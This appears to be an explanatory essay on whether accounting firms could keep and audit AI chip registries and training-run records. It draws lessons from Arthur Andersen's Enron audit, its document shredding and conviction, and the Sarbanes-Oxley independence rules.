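# Audit firm failures, the PCAOB and the keeping of AI compute records

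## Compute records and the three jobs of a record keeper

Companies train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, which run in data centers for weeks or months at a time. People in the field call this processing power "compute". Chips are easier to trace than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of an AI model, which are easy to copy. Each chip is a physical object with a serial number, an owner and an address, and only a few factories can make one. The United States already restricts which countries may buy the most powerful chips, and since about 2023 researchers have proposed standing records of where the chips are and what their owners do with them.

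The proposals involve two kinds of compute record. A chip registry is a list of advanced AI chips with their identifiers, owners, locations and transfers. A training-run record is a log of the chips, time, computation and saved model states that a developer (a company that trains advanced AI models) used to produce one model. A custodian is a body that keeps these records for others and releases them under set rules. Accounting firms are a natural candidate because they have spent more than a century vouching for private companies' figures to outsiders who cannot see the books, but they are paid by the companies they vouch for. Whether such a firm could be trusted with compute records depends on what the records contain and what a custodian has to do with them.

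### What the records would contain

| Record | Field | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Identifier: a serial number, or a cryptographic key inside the chip | Two chips with one number, a sign of a counterfeit or a swapped label |
| Chip registry | Model and date of manufacture | Whether export rules cover the chip |
| Chip registry | Owner, including any parent company | Who holds enough chips for a very large training run |
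| Chip registry | Location | A chip outside the country that its export licence names |
| Chip registry | Transfers: seller, buyer, date | A shipment that left the seller and never reached the buyer |
| Chip registry | Destruction, loss or theft | Implausibly large "losses" |
| Training-run record | Developer and compute provider | One customer spreading a large job over several cloud companies |
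| Training-run record | Number, type and identifiers of chips | Which registered chips did the work, and which have no explanation |
| Training-run record | Start, end and hours of chip use | Periods when chips were busy and no declared job was running |
| Training-run record | Total computation | Whether the run crossed a legal threshold |
| Training-run record | Saved model states | Whether the logged work really produced the model on offer |

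Suppose a distributor sells 1,000 chips, under an export licence, to a data center in Malaysia. The registry would hold the 1,000 serial numbers, the buyer's name and the building's address. An official could pick thirty serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. An operator who had resold half the shipment to China would probably be missing about fifteen of them. Without the registry, the official could count the chips in the building but could not tell whether they were the ones sold under the licence.

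An undeclared training run is harder to catch, because nobody writes a record of it. It can appear only as a hole in the account of everything else the chips did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method for finding such holes, which they call compute accounting. A data center logs what its chips do, lets a verifier check the log, and then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. (A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.) Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the conversion from chips to computation:

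computation = peak speed of one chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

The result is in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, work 21.6 million chip-hours and perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulatory proposals often treat 10^25 FLOP as the point where closer scrutiny begins. A run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours on these chips. An operator who can document only 12 million of the 21.6 million hours could therefore hide such a run in the remaining 9.6 million, while one who can document 20 million could not, because only 1.6 million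 remain.

The sum is sensitive to the utilization figure, which the operator knows better than any outsider. At 50 percent utilization, the same chips deliver a quarter more computation. The sum also depends on the chip registry, since unregistered chips add no hours to it.

Public disclosure is a poor substitute for a training-run record. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about training, sets out the guidance of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI companies. Under that guidance, developers should report much the same fields: total computation, elapsed time, hardware hours, the type and amount of hardware, and the compute provider. But they should report computation to one significant figure, such as 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The true figure could then be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5 × 10^25, a range as large as an entire run at the 10^25 threshold.

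### Who has proposed them

The idea of a registry dates to papers from 2023, but the proposals took their present form in 2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists a dozen illustrative policies, including an international AI chip registry and required reports of training compute from cloud providers and developers. Its nineteen authors, several of them at OpenAI, disagreed considerably about which of the policies were desirable. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the companies that rent out computing power, which already collect usage data for billing. Its argument for the United States relied on Executive Order 14110, which directed cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report the training of highly capable models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

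Later work described how a chip registry would operate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that chipmakers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, so that the registry can track each chip from the factory to the data center to its destruction. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers report to an international body. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material, and notes that a registry is easier to enforce because fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023.

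Avellar and Grunewald propose the version closest to current policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, would run a central registry of serial numbers and owners. If the United States limited how much computing power foreign cloud companies may sell, those companies would also report each customer's computation to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. Foreign data centers that BIS has approved as "validated end users" must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS's general record-keeping rules for exporters do not cover inventory logs, and as of July 2026 its regulations did not directly cover cloud access.

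These plans and the BIS rule for validated data centers assign compute records to agencies, international bodies and cloud companies, not to accounting firms. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Onni Aarne and Grunewald, 2026) comes closest to giving accountants a role. It proposes that importers of certain goods be required to hire a for-profit audit firm that BIS accredits and oversees. An accounting firm might apply for accreditation, but the United States has no accreditation scheme for such auditors yet, and their task would be to find diverted chips rather than to hold the records.

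### Keeping, checking and releasing

Holding a record, checking whether it is true and deciding who may see it are three different jobs. Heim and colleagues similarly treat record keeping and verification as separate capacities of cloud providers, and reporting to the authorities as a related but distinct matter.

Keeping means storing the records for years without loss, alteration or theft. This is demanding because the records are sensitive. A full chip registry shows where a country's AI capacity is, and a saved model state is, in effect, the product itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how to store the sensitive data that verification may require. Its options include leaving the data with its owner until a verifier asks for it, or deleting it after a few days. Both would reduce the damage from a leak, but they work against the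 purpose of a custodian, which is to ensure that someone other than the developer still has the evidence a year later.

A perfectly kept record can still be false. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on export compliance, applies the old computing phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to audits of every kind. It points out that the certificates in which buyers state how they will use a product rest on the buyers' own word. Because a smuggler will sign a false certificate, checkers have to look outside the file, at the data center floor, the factory's shipping records or the chips' own signals. Inspectors on the data center floor can also be deceived. According to a 2026 US indictment that Avellar and Grunewald recount, three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged dummy servers with serial-number stickers in place of equipment that had already gone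 to China.

Releasing records means deciding who sees what, and when. For example, a regulator might see a record after an incident, or a treaty partner might see one on request. A custodian can fail by leaking records, and Sastry and colleagues list the loss of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the main risks of compute governance. It can also fail by withholding a record, and the developer will press hardest for this when the record would hurt it, which is also when the record matters most.

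A government, a cloud provider, a non-profit or an accounting firm could do these jobs. A government can compel answers and send inspectors, though it may lack the staff. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department audit found regulators did not consistently verify where controlled exports to China ended up. A cloud provider already has the usage data, but the largest providers train advanced models themselves or have close partnerships with companies that do, so they would be reporting on themselves or on their best customers. A non-profit could be independent of the industry if its funding came from elsewhere, but it would need a law or treaty to compel answers. An accounting firm has trained staff, offices in many countries and established practices for handling evidence, but it would be paid by the company it examines.

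Accounting firms mostly check records. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal framework for AI systems, follows ordinary practice, in which the company produces the records and the auditor tests their integrity and completeness. If an outside platform holds the records, the auditor will normally want a "service organisation controls" report, an independent examination of whether the platform's safeguards work. Keeping records for other people's benefit would be a new line of business for accounting firms, and a firm that both kept and checked the records would be auditing its own work.

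### How a financial audit works

A financial audit begins with claims that the company's managers make. If a company reports that it owns AI chips worth $300 million, its managers are asserting that the chips exist, that they belong to the company, that the total leaves none out, and that $300 million is a fair value. The managers are responsible for these claims, and the auditor's job is to gather enough evidence to judge whether the claims are right.

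The auditor starts by working out where a serious error or fraud is most likely, and how large a mistake would have to be to change a reader's decisions. Staff then test the accounts by inspecting invoices, counting a sample of the chips, recalculating the depreciation and questioning the people who run the warehouse. For some items they seek confirmation, which is evidence directly from an outside party, such as a bank telling the auditor how much money is in the company's account. Auditors don't check everything, and the standard they work to is "reasonable assurance", which is high but well short of certainty.

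All of this goes into the audit papers, the auditor's own file of evidence and reasoning. Investors do not normally see that file, only the opinion, a short report in which the auditor states whether the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. If the managers will not correct a serious error in the accounts, the auditor can qualify the opinion or declare the accounts misleading. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion. Shareholders, lenders and suppliers rely partly on the opinion when they decide what to do with their money.

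Existence and completeness are the two assertions that matter most for compute records. Existence means that everything on the list is real, and the auditor tests it by starting from the list and looking for each chip. Completeness means that everything real is on the list, so the auditor works in the opposite direction, from the warehouse floor or the supplier's invoices back to the list. Completeness is usually harder to test, since the list doesn't show what is missing from it. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI agreements in nearly the same way: a verifier must confirm that declared uses of compute are what the declaring party claims, and must also rule out undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones.

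A company that wants to impress investors tends to overstate its assets, so an auditor's main worry about assets is existence, meaning whether the recorded items are really there. A developer evading a compute rule would understate its chips, so an auditor would treat them more like debts, which companies are tempted to leave out, and check whether the records are complete. A chip smuggled out of Malaysia fails the existence test there and the completeness test wherever it turns up, while a secret training run fails only the completeness test.

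A financial audit also normally looks back over a year that has already ended, so an auditor on that schedule would arrive after the 90-day run in the example above was over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes either embedded auditors with at least the access of an ordinary employee or devices that continuously send out a small, agreed amount of data. US regulators use the first approach for the most important financial institutions and for nuclear plant safety.

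### Who buys the audit

In most financial audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as "auditee pays." Most of the people who rely on the auditor's opinion are outside the company.

Companies hire and pay their own auditors for ordinary reasons. Only the company can open its books, so the contract has to involve the company. There may be hundreds of thousands of shareholders, each with a small stake, and none would pay millions of dollars for an audit that all the others could read for free. Public companies also need audited accounts to stay listed, so they have a reason to buy an audit whether or not they want the scrutiny. Shareholders bear the cost in the end, through lower profits, but the auditor deals with the company when it finds a problem.

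A critical opinion hurts the company that hired the auditor, and that company can hire another firm next year. Defenders of the arrangement answer that an audit firm sells its reputation, and that a firm with thousands of clients would be foolish to risk its reputation and lawsuits for the sake of one. That argument holds if outsiders are likely to discover a bad audit and if the person making the decision bears the loss. Neither is certain, because a careless audit and a careful one usually end in the same short opinion, and the career of the partner in charge may depend on one large client. That dependence was one of the questions raised by Arthur Andersen's work for Enron.

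The buyer and the reader of an audit would probably be further apart for compute records than for financial accounts. An investor who loses money on false accounts can at least sell the shares or sue. The people relying on a training-run record might be a regulator, a foreign government or a rival developer that had held back because it believed others were doing the same, and few of them would have a contract with the auditor or an obvious claim for damages. Aarne and Grunewald would have BIS oversee the export auditors, so a firm that overlooked smuggling would answer to the government as well as to its client. But the importer would still hire the auditor, and an importer with something to hide would have a strong reason to look for a firm that rarely finds anything.

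## Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron was formed in 1985 as a natural gas pipeline company in Houston and became a trader of energy contracts during the 1990s. By 2001 it ranked as the seventh largest listed company in the United States. Arthur Andersen, one of the five accounting firms then big enough to audit such a company, had been its auditor from the start, according to a complaint by the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, and Andersen gave up auditing listed companies nine months later. In those nine months, investigators opened the files of both firms, which show how Andersen treated a client it had doubts about and what it did with its own records once they became dangerous to it.

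### How Enron hid debts and losses

Enron relied on special purpose entities, which are separate companies set up for one narrow task, such as holding a single investment. According to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), the inquiry that Enron's board ordered into the company's collapse, Enron could leave an entity's debts off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and put in at least 3 percent of its assets, with that money at risk throughout. An entity with $100 million of assets could therefore borrow $97 million without the debt appearing on Enron's balance sheet, as long as the independent owner controlled it and risked the other $3 million.

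Enron failed to meet even that low bar. In 1997 it needed a new partner for an investment fund called JEDI, or it would have had to put JEDI's debt on its own books. Its finance staff created a partnership called Chewco to take the place. Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran it. They found no outside investor for the 3 percent and financed Chewco almost entirely with loans, but Enron kept both Chewco and JEDI off its balance sheet. In November 2001 Enron corrected this, along with a similar error at LJM1, a partnership that Fastow ran himself:

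| Year | Net income first reported | Amount to be removed | Debt left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | $628 million |

Enron's restatement cut its reported profit over four years by about 19 percent. Its original accounts had also omitted debt, so they failed the audit test of completeness. Compute records that omitted a secret training run would fail the same test.

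Enron used other entities, called Raptors, to hide losses. Suppose Enron owned shares in an internet company worth $100 million. A company can pay a bank to cover losses on such shares, but Enron instead put its own stock into a Raptor, which promised to cover them. If the shares fell to $60 million, Enron recorded a $40 million gain on the promise, which cancelled the loss in its accounts. But the Raptor could keep its promise only if the Enron stock it held was worth enough to cover the loss. Powers and colleagues calculate that the Raptors supplied $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000.

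Then Enron's stock fell along with the investments, and two of the four Raptors could no longer pay. In March 2001 Enron avoided a charge of more than $500 million by moving over $800 million of contracts for its own stock into the Raptors just before the quarter ended. It closed the Raptors in September. On October 16 it announced a $544 million after-tax charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, the value left to owners after debts.

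### What Andersen knew

Andersen had helped design much of this. According to Enron's records, the firm charged $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals alone, on top of its regular audit fees. Powers and colleagues conclude that Andersen failed to provide the objective judgment that should have stopped the Raptors. Andersen (2002) called their report a "self-review" meant to shift blame from Enron's directors. The complaint has some merit, since Powers's co-author Winokur had sat on Enron's board throughout, although he took no part in the report's judgments on the board.

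*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on over a million pages of subpoenaed material. In February 1999 David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of the Enron audit, gave the board's audit committee a one-page sheet that rated several of Enron's accounting practices "H", for high risk. On his own copy he wrote that Andersen was "on board with all of these, but many push limits". His colleague Thomas Bauer confirmed through a lawyer that the team had told the committee this. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, did not remember hearing it, and said that Andersen usually described itself as comfortable.

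Both accounts can be true, because Andersen told the directors that the accounting was risky but recommended no change and kept approving the financial statements. A director who wanted reassurance could find it in that approval. None of the audit committee members the subcommittee interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen.

The doubts were plainer inside the firm. Andersen put Enron in its "maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000, and one analysis listed "form over substance transactions" among the reasons. On February 5, 2001, fourteen senior partners met to decide whether to keep the client. According to an e-mail written the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the size of the LJM deals and Enron's dependence on what someone called "intelligent gambling". They kept Enron, reasoning that Andersen had the right people and processes to manage the risk. A week later Duncan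 told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures about Fastow's partnerships and would issue a clean opinion.

Carl Bass worked in the Professional Standards Group, a unit of accounting experts that advised Andersen's audit teams. He had objected to Enron's methods since 1999, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. He doubted a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a venture with the video chain Blockbuster. "The client's proposed accounting nonetheless was sustained," he wrote in an e-mail that Fox News quoted. Some of the Houston team's memos wrongly recorded him as supporting parts of the Raptors that he had opposed, and the team did not correct them until the autumn of 2001.

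In March 2001, Andersen took Bass off Enron work at Enron's request. An executive's handwritten note reads "Client sees need to replace Carl". Bass had never complained to Enron about the Raptors and could not understand how Enron knew that anyone had consulted him. Someone had evidently told Enron about his criticism inside the firm. His removal gave other experts in his group good reason to keep their objections mild.

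The group also lacked the power to stop an audit team. In the first quarter of 2001, Enron wanted to combine the four Raptors so that profits in some would hide losses in others. Duncan's team allowed this, although Andersen's experts in Chicago had called it a "black and white" violation of accounting rules, according to an appeal court's opinion in the later criminal case, *United States v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (Higginbotham, 2004).

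### Under 1 percent of the firm, a quarter of the office

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for non-audit services. Prosecutors later put the firm's billings to Enron for the year at $58 million. Andersen's worldwide revenue was roughly $9 billion, so Enron supplied about 0.6 percent of it. Enron's share was far larger in Houston, where it accounted for about 27 percent of the audit fees that Andersen's office earned from listed companies, according to Paul Healy and Krishna Palepu's *The Fall of Enron* (2003).

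If Andersen had acted as a single person guarding its own money, the first figure suggests that it would have confronted Enron or left. The client brought in $52 million a year, while a scandal could cost the firm its whole $9 billion. Leaving costs aside, keeping Enron was a bad bargain if it added more than about 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of ruin:

$52 million ÷ $9,000 million ≈ 0.6 percent

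This is the reputation argument for letting companies pay their own auditors, put into numbers.

The Houston partners had different incentives. More than a hundred people worked on the Enron account, many of them only in Enron's building. Losing the client would have meant moving or dismissing staff and explaining the loss to the rest of the firm. It could also have ended the career of Duncan, who had led the team since 1997. But if the audit failed, most of the losses would fall on partners in other cities who had never met the client. Given the Houston figure, we would therefore expect the office to give way on one disputed entry after another, which is close to what happened.

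Office pressure doesn't explain the February meeting as well, because the partners there were deciding for the whole firm. They may have expected Enron to grow. Higginbotham's opinion mentions a projection of $100 million in revenue from Enron for 2001, but that was only about 1 percent of the firm's total. More likely, they underestimated the danger. At the time, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, had never fined a big accounting firm as much as $7 million. It first did so in June 2001, four months after the meeting, when it fined Andersen that amount over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish collection company that had corrected its earnings by more than $1.7 billion. The fine equalled only seven weeks of Enron's fees.

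The split between audit and other work matters less than it first appears. Enron's directors liked having Andersen both audit and advise the company, while the Senate's expert witnesses condemned the arrangement because the firm ended up checking its own advice. Selling Enron no advice would have removed that conflict, but a $25 million audit would still have made Enron a client whose fees the Houston office could hardly afford to lose.

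### October and November 2001

According to the Los Angeles Times article *Enron Exec Warned Auditors on Practices*, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president who had once worked at Andersen, called the firm on August 20 to warn it about Enron's accounts, and her contact passed the warning to the partners in charge. The SEC opened an informal inquiry at the end of August.

Andersen's document policy told staff to keep the audit papers and destroy drafts, notes and other leftover material when an audit ended. It also forbade destruction when someone threatened litigation. The Enron team largely ignored the policy until October. The dates in the table come from Rehnquist's Supreme Court opinion (2005) in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, Higginbotham, and the government's brief by Clement, Wray and Collery in *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States*.

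| Date in 2001 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 8 | Andersen contacts outside lawyers about possible Enron lawsuits |
| October 9 | Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, notes that an SEC investigation is "highly probable" |
| October 10 | Michael Odom, a Houston partner, tells 89 staff that if they destroy a paper under the policy the day before a lawsuit, "that's great" |
| October 12 | Temple logs Enron as a government investigation, then suggests that Odom remind the team of the policy; he forwards her e-mail to Duncan |
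| October 16 | Enron announces its losses |
| October 17 | The SEC writes to Enron, asking for documents |
| October 19 | Andersen receives a copy of the SEC's letter; Temple e-mails the policy to one of the accounting experts |
| October 20 | Temple tells a conference call on the crisis to "make sure to follow the policy" |
| October 23 | Duncan calls an urgent meeting and directs the whole Enron team to comply |
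| October 25 | Just under 2,500 pounds of paper leave for shredding, against a usual load of under 500 |
| October 26 | Another partner sees Duncan shredding and warns him that the timing is bad |
| October 30 | The SEC opens a formal investigation |
| October 31 | Duncan starts to destroy a document marked "smoking gun" in front of an Andersen investigator, who cautions him |
| November 8 | The SEC serves subpoenas on Enron and Andersen |
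| November 9 | Duncan's assistant e-mails the team: "No more shredding" |

The Houston team sent almost two tons of paper for shredding. Clement and colleagues add that staff deleted tens of thousands of e-mails and other electronic files, at least three times the usual number. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Andersen Memo Cites Objections* that the firm gave no order to preserve anything until November 9.

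Andersen's leaders blamed the Houston office. The firm dismissed Duncan in January 2002, and that month an Andersen managing director told the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations that the destruction stemmed from Duncan's meeting of October 23, as CFO, a finance magazine, reported. Duncan and Odom pointed instead to the e-mail from head office, according to unnamed sources who spoke to CNN/Money (2002). Temple sent that e-mail eleven days before the meeting, which supports Duncan and Odom on where the reminders began. The timing doesn't settle what she intended, and the policy she cited, read in full, required people to stop destroying documents.

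At the trial, Andersen's lawyers said Duncan had wanted untidy files cleared before supervisors visited from Chicago. They pointed to some 1,660 boxes of desk files that had survived and to duplicates of important papers. The Herald-Standard, a Pennsylvania newspaper, reported from the courtroom that Duncan had even kept Watkins's allegations in his own files. A careful plan to destroy the evidence would probably have included those, but people can destroy evidence clumsily. Clearing out drafts and handwritten notes would also have left a file that held Andersen's conclusions without the doubts that preceded them.

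### Conviction, collapse and reversal

A federal grand jury indicted the whole firm on March 7, 2002, on one count of corruptly persuading its staff to withhold or alter documents. The government made the indictment public a week later, according to *Enron*, a course reader by Baird and Picker (2002). Duncan pleaded guilty in April and testified for the prosecution. The jury deliberated for seven days and reported that it could not agree. The judge told it to keep trying, and after three more days, on June 15, it found Andersen guilty. The sentence was a $500,000 fine and five years' probation.

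That fine equaled half a week's fees from Enron. The conviction mattered more because the SEC does not let convicted felons audit listed companies, but in practice the firm had collapsed before the verdict. Enron had dismissed it on January 17, 2002, other large clients left through the winter and spring, and foreign partners took their offices to rival firms. Andersen agreed to stop auditing listed companies by August 31. Very few of the about 85,000 people it had employed worldwide had ever worked on Enron. Clients punished the firm severely for a bad audit, as they should under the reputation argument, but only after Enron had failed and the shredding was public.

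On May 31, 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The statute made it a crime to "knowingly... corruptly" persuade another person to withhold or destroy documents for an official proceeding. Rehnquist wrote that persuading someone to withhold information is often innocent, as when a mother advises her son to use his right to silence or a manager tells staff to follow an ordinary document policy. Persuasion is therefore a crime under the statute only if the persuader knows they are doing wrong.

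The trial judge had told the jurors that they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful". At the prosecutors' request, she had also dropped the word "dishonestly" from the usual definition of "corruptly" and added "impede" to "subvert or undermine". Anyone who gets in the way of an inquiry impedes it, so the definition no longer separated guilty acts from innocent ones. The Court also faulted the instructions for not requiring the jurors to link the destruction to any particular proceeding that Andersen had in mind.

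The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without finding Andersen innocent. By then almost nothing was left of the firm to punish, and prosecutors did not retry the case. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) argues in *Arthur Andersen, LLP v. United States* that the whole conviction depended on one lawyer's edits to one memo. This apparently refers to Temple's advice that Duncan delete wording which suggested Andersen thought Enron's October announcement was misleading. The jury's long deadlock gives that claim some support, though jurors had also heard Duncan admit that he meant to obstruct the SEC.

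The Court accepted that companies commonly adopt document policies "in part to keep certain information" from others, including the government. This may be the most important line in the opinion for a custodian of compute records. A firm that held a developer's training logs could lawfully delete them on schedule unless a statute or contract required it to keep them. By 2005, Congress had already tightened the law for auditors through the retention rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

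### Fees, culture or weak rules

Andersen's defenders blamed Enron. *Enron's auditor admits accounting error* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2001) reports that C. E. Andrews, who ran the firm's audit practice, told a Senate committee that Andersen's own error accounted for 20 percent of the restatement. The figure fits the LJM1 correction, which made up $103 million of the $508 million in lost profit. The firm claimed that Enron had withheld critical information about Chewco, which accounted for the larger part of the restatement. The Los Angeles Times (2002) judged that the memo Andersen offered as proof fell well short of clearing the firm. Powers and colleagues, who could not question Kopper or Andersen about Chewco, did not decide whether carelessness or self-interest was to blame.

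Even if Enron deceived Andersen about Chewco, that would not explain Andersen's handling of the Raptors. Andersen charged more than $1 million for its work on them, and its own experts objected to Enron's accounting for them.

Weak accounting rules gave Enron an opportunity to hide debt. A rule that lets a company hide $97 of debt with $3 of outside money encourages abuse, and Enron's published notes on its dealings with Fastow were almost unreadable but not plainly illegal. However, Enron broke the 3 percent rule at Chewco and LJM1. Stricter rules would have made a refusal easier for Duncan's team to justify, but would not have given the team a motive to refuse. The team had already ignored its experts on what they considered a clear violation.

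The case for blaming Andersen's culture rests on how close the firm had become to Enron. Andersen's staff had their own floor in Enron's headquarters, carried Enron identity cards and wore Enron golf shirts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds*. Enron's chief accounting officer, its treasurer and dozens of its other employees had come from Andersen. The Waste Management case, and the SEC's fraud complaint against an Andersen partner over the appliance maker Sunbeam, suggest that the firm's problems went beyond Enron.

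If Andersen as a whole had a worse culture than its rivals, its other audits should have been worse too. The law professors Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey tested this in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004) by counting how often about 1,000 large listed companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. After allowing for the client's size, region and industry, they found no significant difference between Andersen's clients and those of the other large firms. The test counts only errors that came to light, and it gives a small correction the same weight as Enron's. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Andersen was the one bad firm among sound ones.

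In a 2005 study of Houston companies alone, the accounting researcher Gopal Krishnan found that Andersen's clients were slower to let bad news into their earnings than clients of other large auditors. The two studies and the 27 percent figure suggest that the problem lay with the office rather than the firm. This makes Andersen's failure harder to dismiss as history, since every large accounting firm has offices that depend on a few big clients.

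### Too few to fail

Andersen's collapse left four firms able to audit the largest companies: Deloitte, EY (then Ernst & Young), KPMG and PwC. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that these four audited about 78 percent of American listed companies, and that those clients made 99 percent of all listed companies' sales. A big multinational often had fewer than four firms to choose from, because one might audit its main competitor and another might sell it consulting work that would compromise an audit. If a second firm had collapsed, some companies might have had no suitable auditor.

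The next case was against KPMG, which had sold wealthy clients tax shelters that produced at least $11 billion in false losses, according to the Justice Department. The firm admitted to criminal conduct in 2005, and the evidence was at least as strong as the evidence against Andersen. That August, three months after the Supreme Court's ruling, the department charged KPMG with conspiracy but agreed to drop the charge if the firm met its conditions. KPMG paid $456 million, closed part of its tax practice and accepted an outside monitor. Alberto Gonzales, the attorney general, said that the agreement protected innocent workers from the effects of a conviction. Prosecutors also charged individual partners and managers, and a judge dismissed the case against the firm in early 2007.

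The settlement cost more than 900 times the fine a court had imposed on Andersen, and it spared thousands of employees who had sold no tax shelters. But it also showed the remaining firms that the government would try hard to avoid closing one of them. That weakens the reputation argument, which depends on a dishonest auditor being able to lose everything. If one of the four firms also held the compute records of several AI developers and was caught destroying them, the government would have even more reason to keep it open.

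## The Sarbanes-Oxley rules on independence and audit records

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), better known as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, was passed six weeks after a jury convicted Andersen. It limits what an auditor may sell to a company it audits and makes it a crime to destroy audit papers too early. It also created the PCAOB, the public board that inspects auditors. The independence rules apply to auditors of "issuers", roughly the companies whose shares or bonds trade publicly and those that have filed to offer them to the public. A privately owned AI developer therefore falls outside these rules until it files to sell shares, although the accounting profession's own code still binds its auditor.

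### The independence rules

| Section | Rule | Aim | What stayed legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | An auditor may not sell an audit client any of eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, financial systems design, valuation, internal audit and management functions | Keep auditors from checking their own work | Tax work and most services not on the list |
| 202 | The client's audit committee must approve the auditor's work in advance | Keep managers from rewarding a compliant auditor with other contracts | Large fees for approved work |
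| 203 | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must step down after five years in a row | Keep partners from growing too close to a client | The same firm staying for decades |
| 206 | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that audit in the past year | Keep auditors from going easy on a future employer | Moves to lower posts, or after a longer gap |
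| 301 | A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Keep managers from choosing who checks them | Payment by the audited company |

The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, issued in November 2000, had allowed an auditor to design a client's financial systems on certain conditions and to do up to 40 percent of a large client's internal audit work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned both.

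If the Act had been in force during the 1990s, it would have changed less at Enron than one might expect. Section 201 would have ended Andersen's internal audit work there. It would probably have allowed the $5.7 million of advice on the LJM and Chewco deals, because the list of banned services does not include advice on how to account for a deal. The rotation rule would have let David Duncan stay through 2001, because he had led the Enron audit only since 1997. The one-year limit would not have applied to Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, because he had left Andersen about ten years before the collapse.

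Sections 204 and 301 would have mattered more. Section 204 requires the auditor to tell the audit committee which other acceptable accounting treatments it has discussed with managers, and which one it prefers. Duncan, who warned Enron's committee but recommended no change, would have had to name the alternatives, making it harder for the directors to come away only reassured. Section 301 forbids audit committee members to take consulting fees from the company. Enron had been paying one member, the British politician John Wakeham, $6,000 a month for advice, according to the Senate subcommittee's report.

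Congress still had companies pay their own auditors. Section 301 requires each company to provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee" for its auditor. This moved the funding decision from the managers to a few directors, who have less to gain from flattering accounts but still sit on the company's board. Congress funded the PCAOB differently. Section 109 of the same Act charges listed companies a compulsory fee in proportion to their market value, so a company cannot withhold money from an inspector it dislikes.

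Congress also asked for a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms every few years. The General Accounting Office reported in 2003 that this might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence. Nearly all the largest firms told it that the first year of an audit would cost over 20 percent more than later years, since a new team has to learn the business. Those firms had an interest in the answer, but the extra work is real, and a new auditor would have struggled with Enron's accounts.

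### Whether non-audit fees harm audits

The ban on consulting rests on the idea that an auditor who also earns large advisory fees will give way more easily to a client. From 2001, companies had to publish what they paid their auditors, so researchers could test this. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson examined "discretionary accruals" at about 3,000 companies. These are the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain from the company's sales and assets. Companies that spent a larger share of their auditor fees on non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals. They were also more likely to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts, a common sign of adjusted profits. Their share prices fell slightly when the fees were disclosed.

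Other researchers reworked the test and got different results. When Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) controlled for company performance in a similar sample of about 3,200 companies, most of the link disappeared. David Larcker and Scott Richardson (2004) found a link across 5,815 company-years, but traced it to about 8.5 percent of the sample. They also found that companies paying higher fees, for audit or other work, tended to have smaller accruals.

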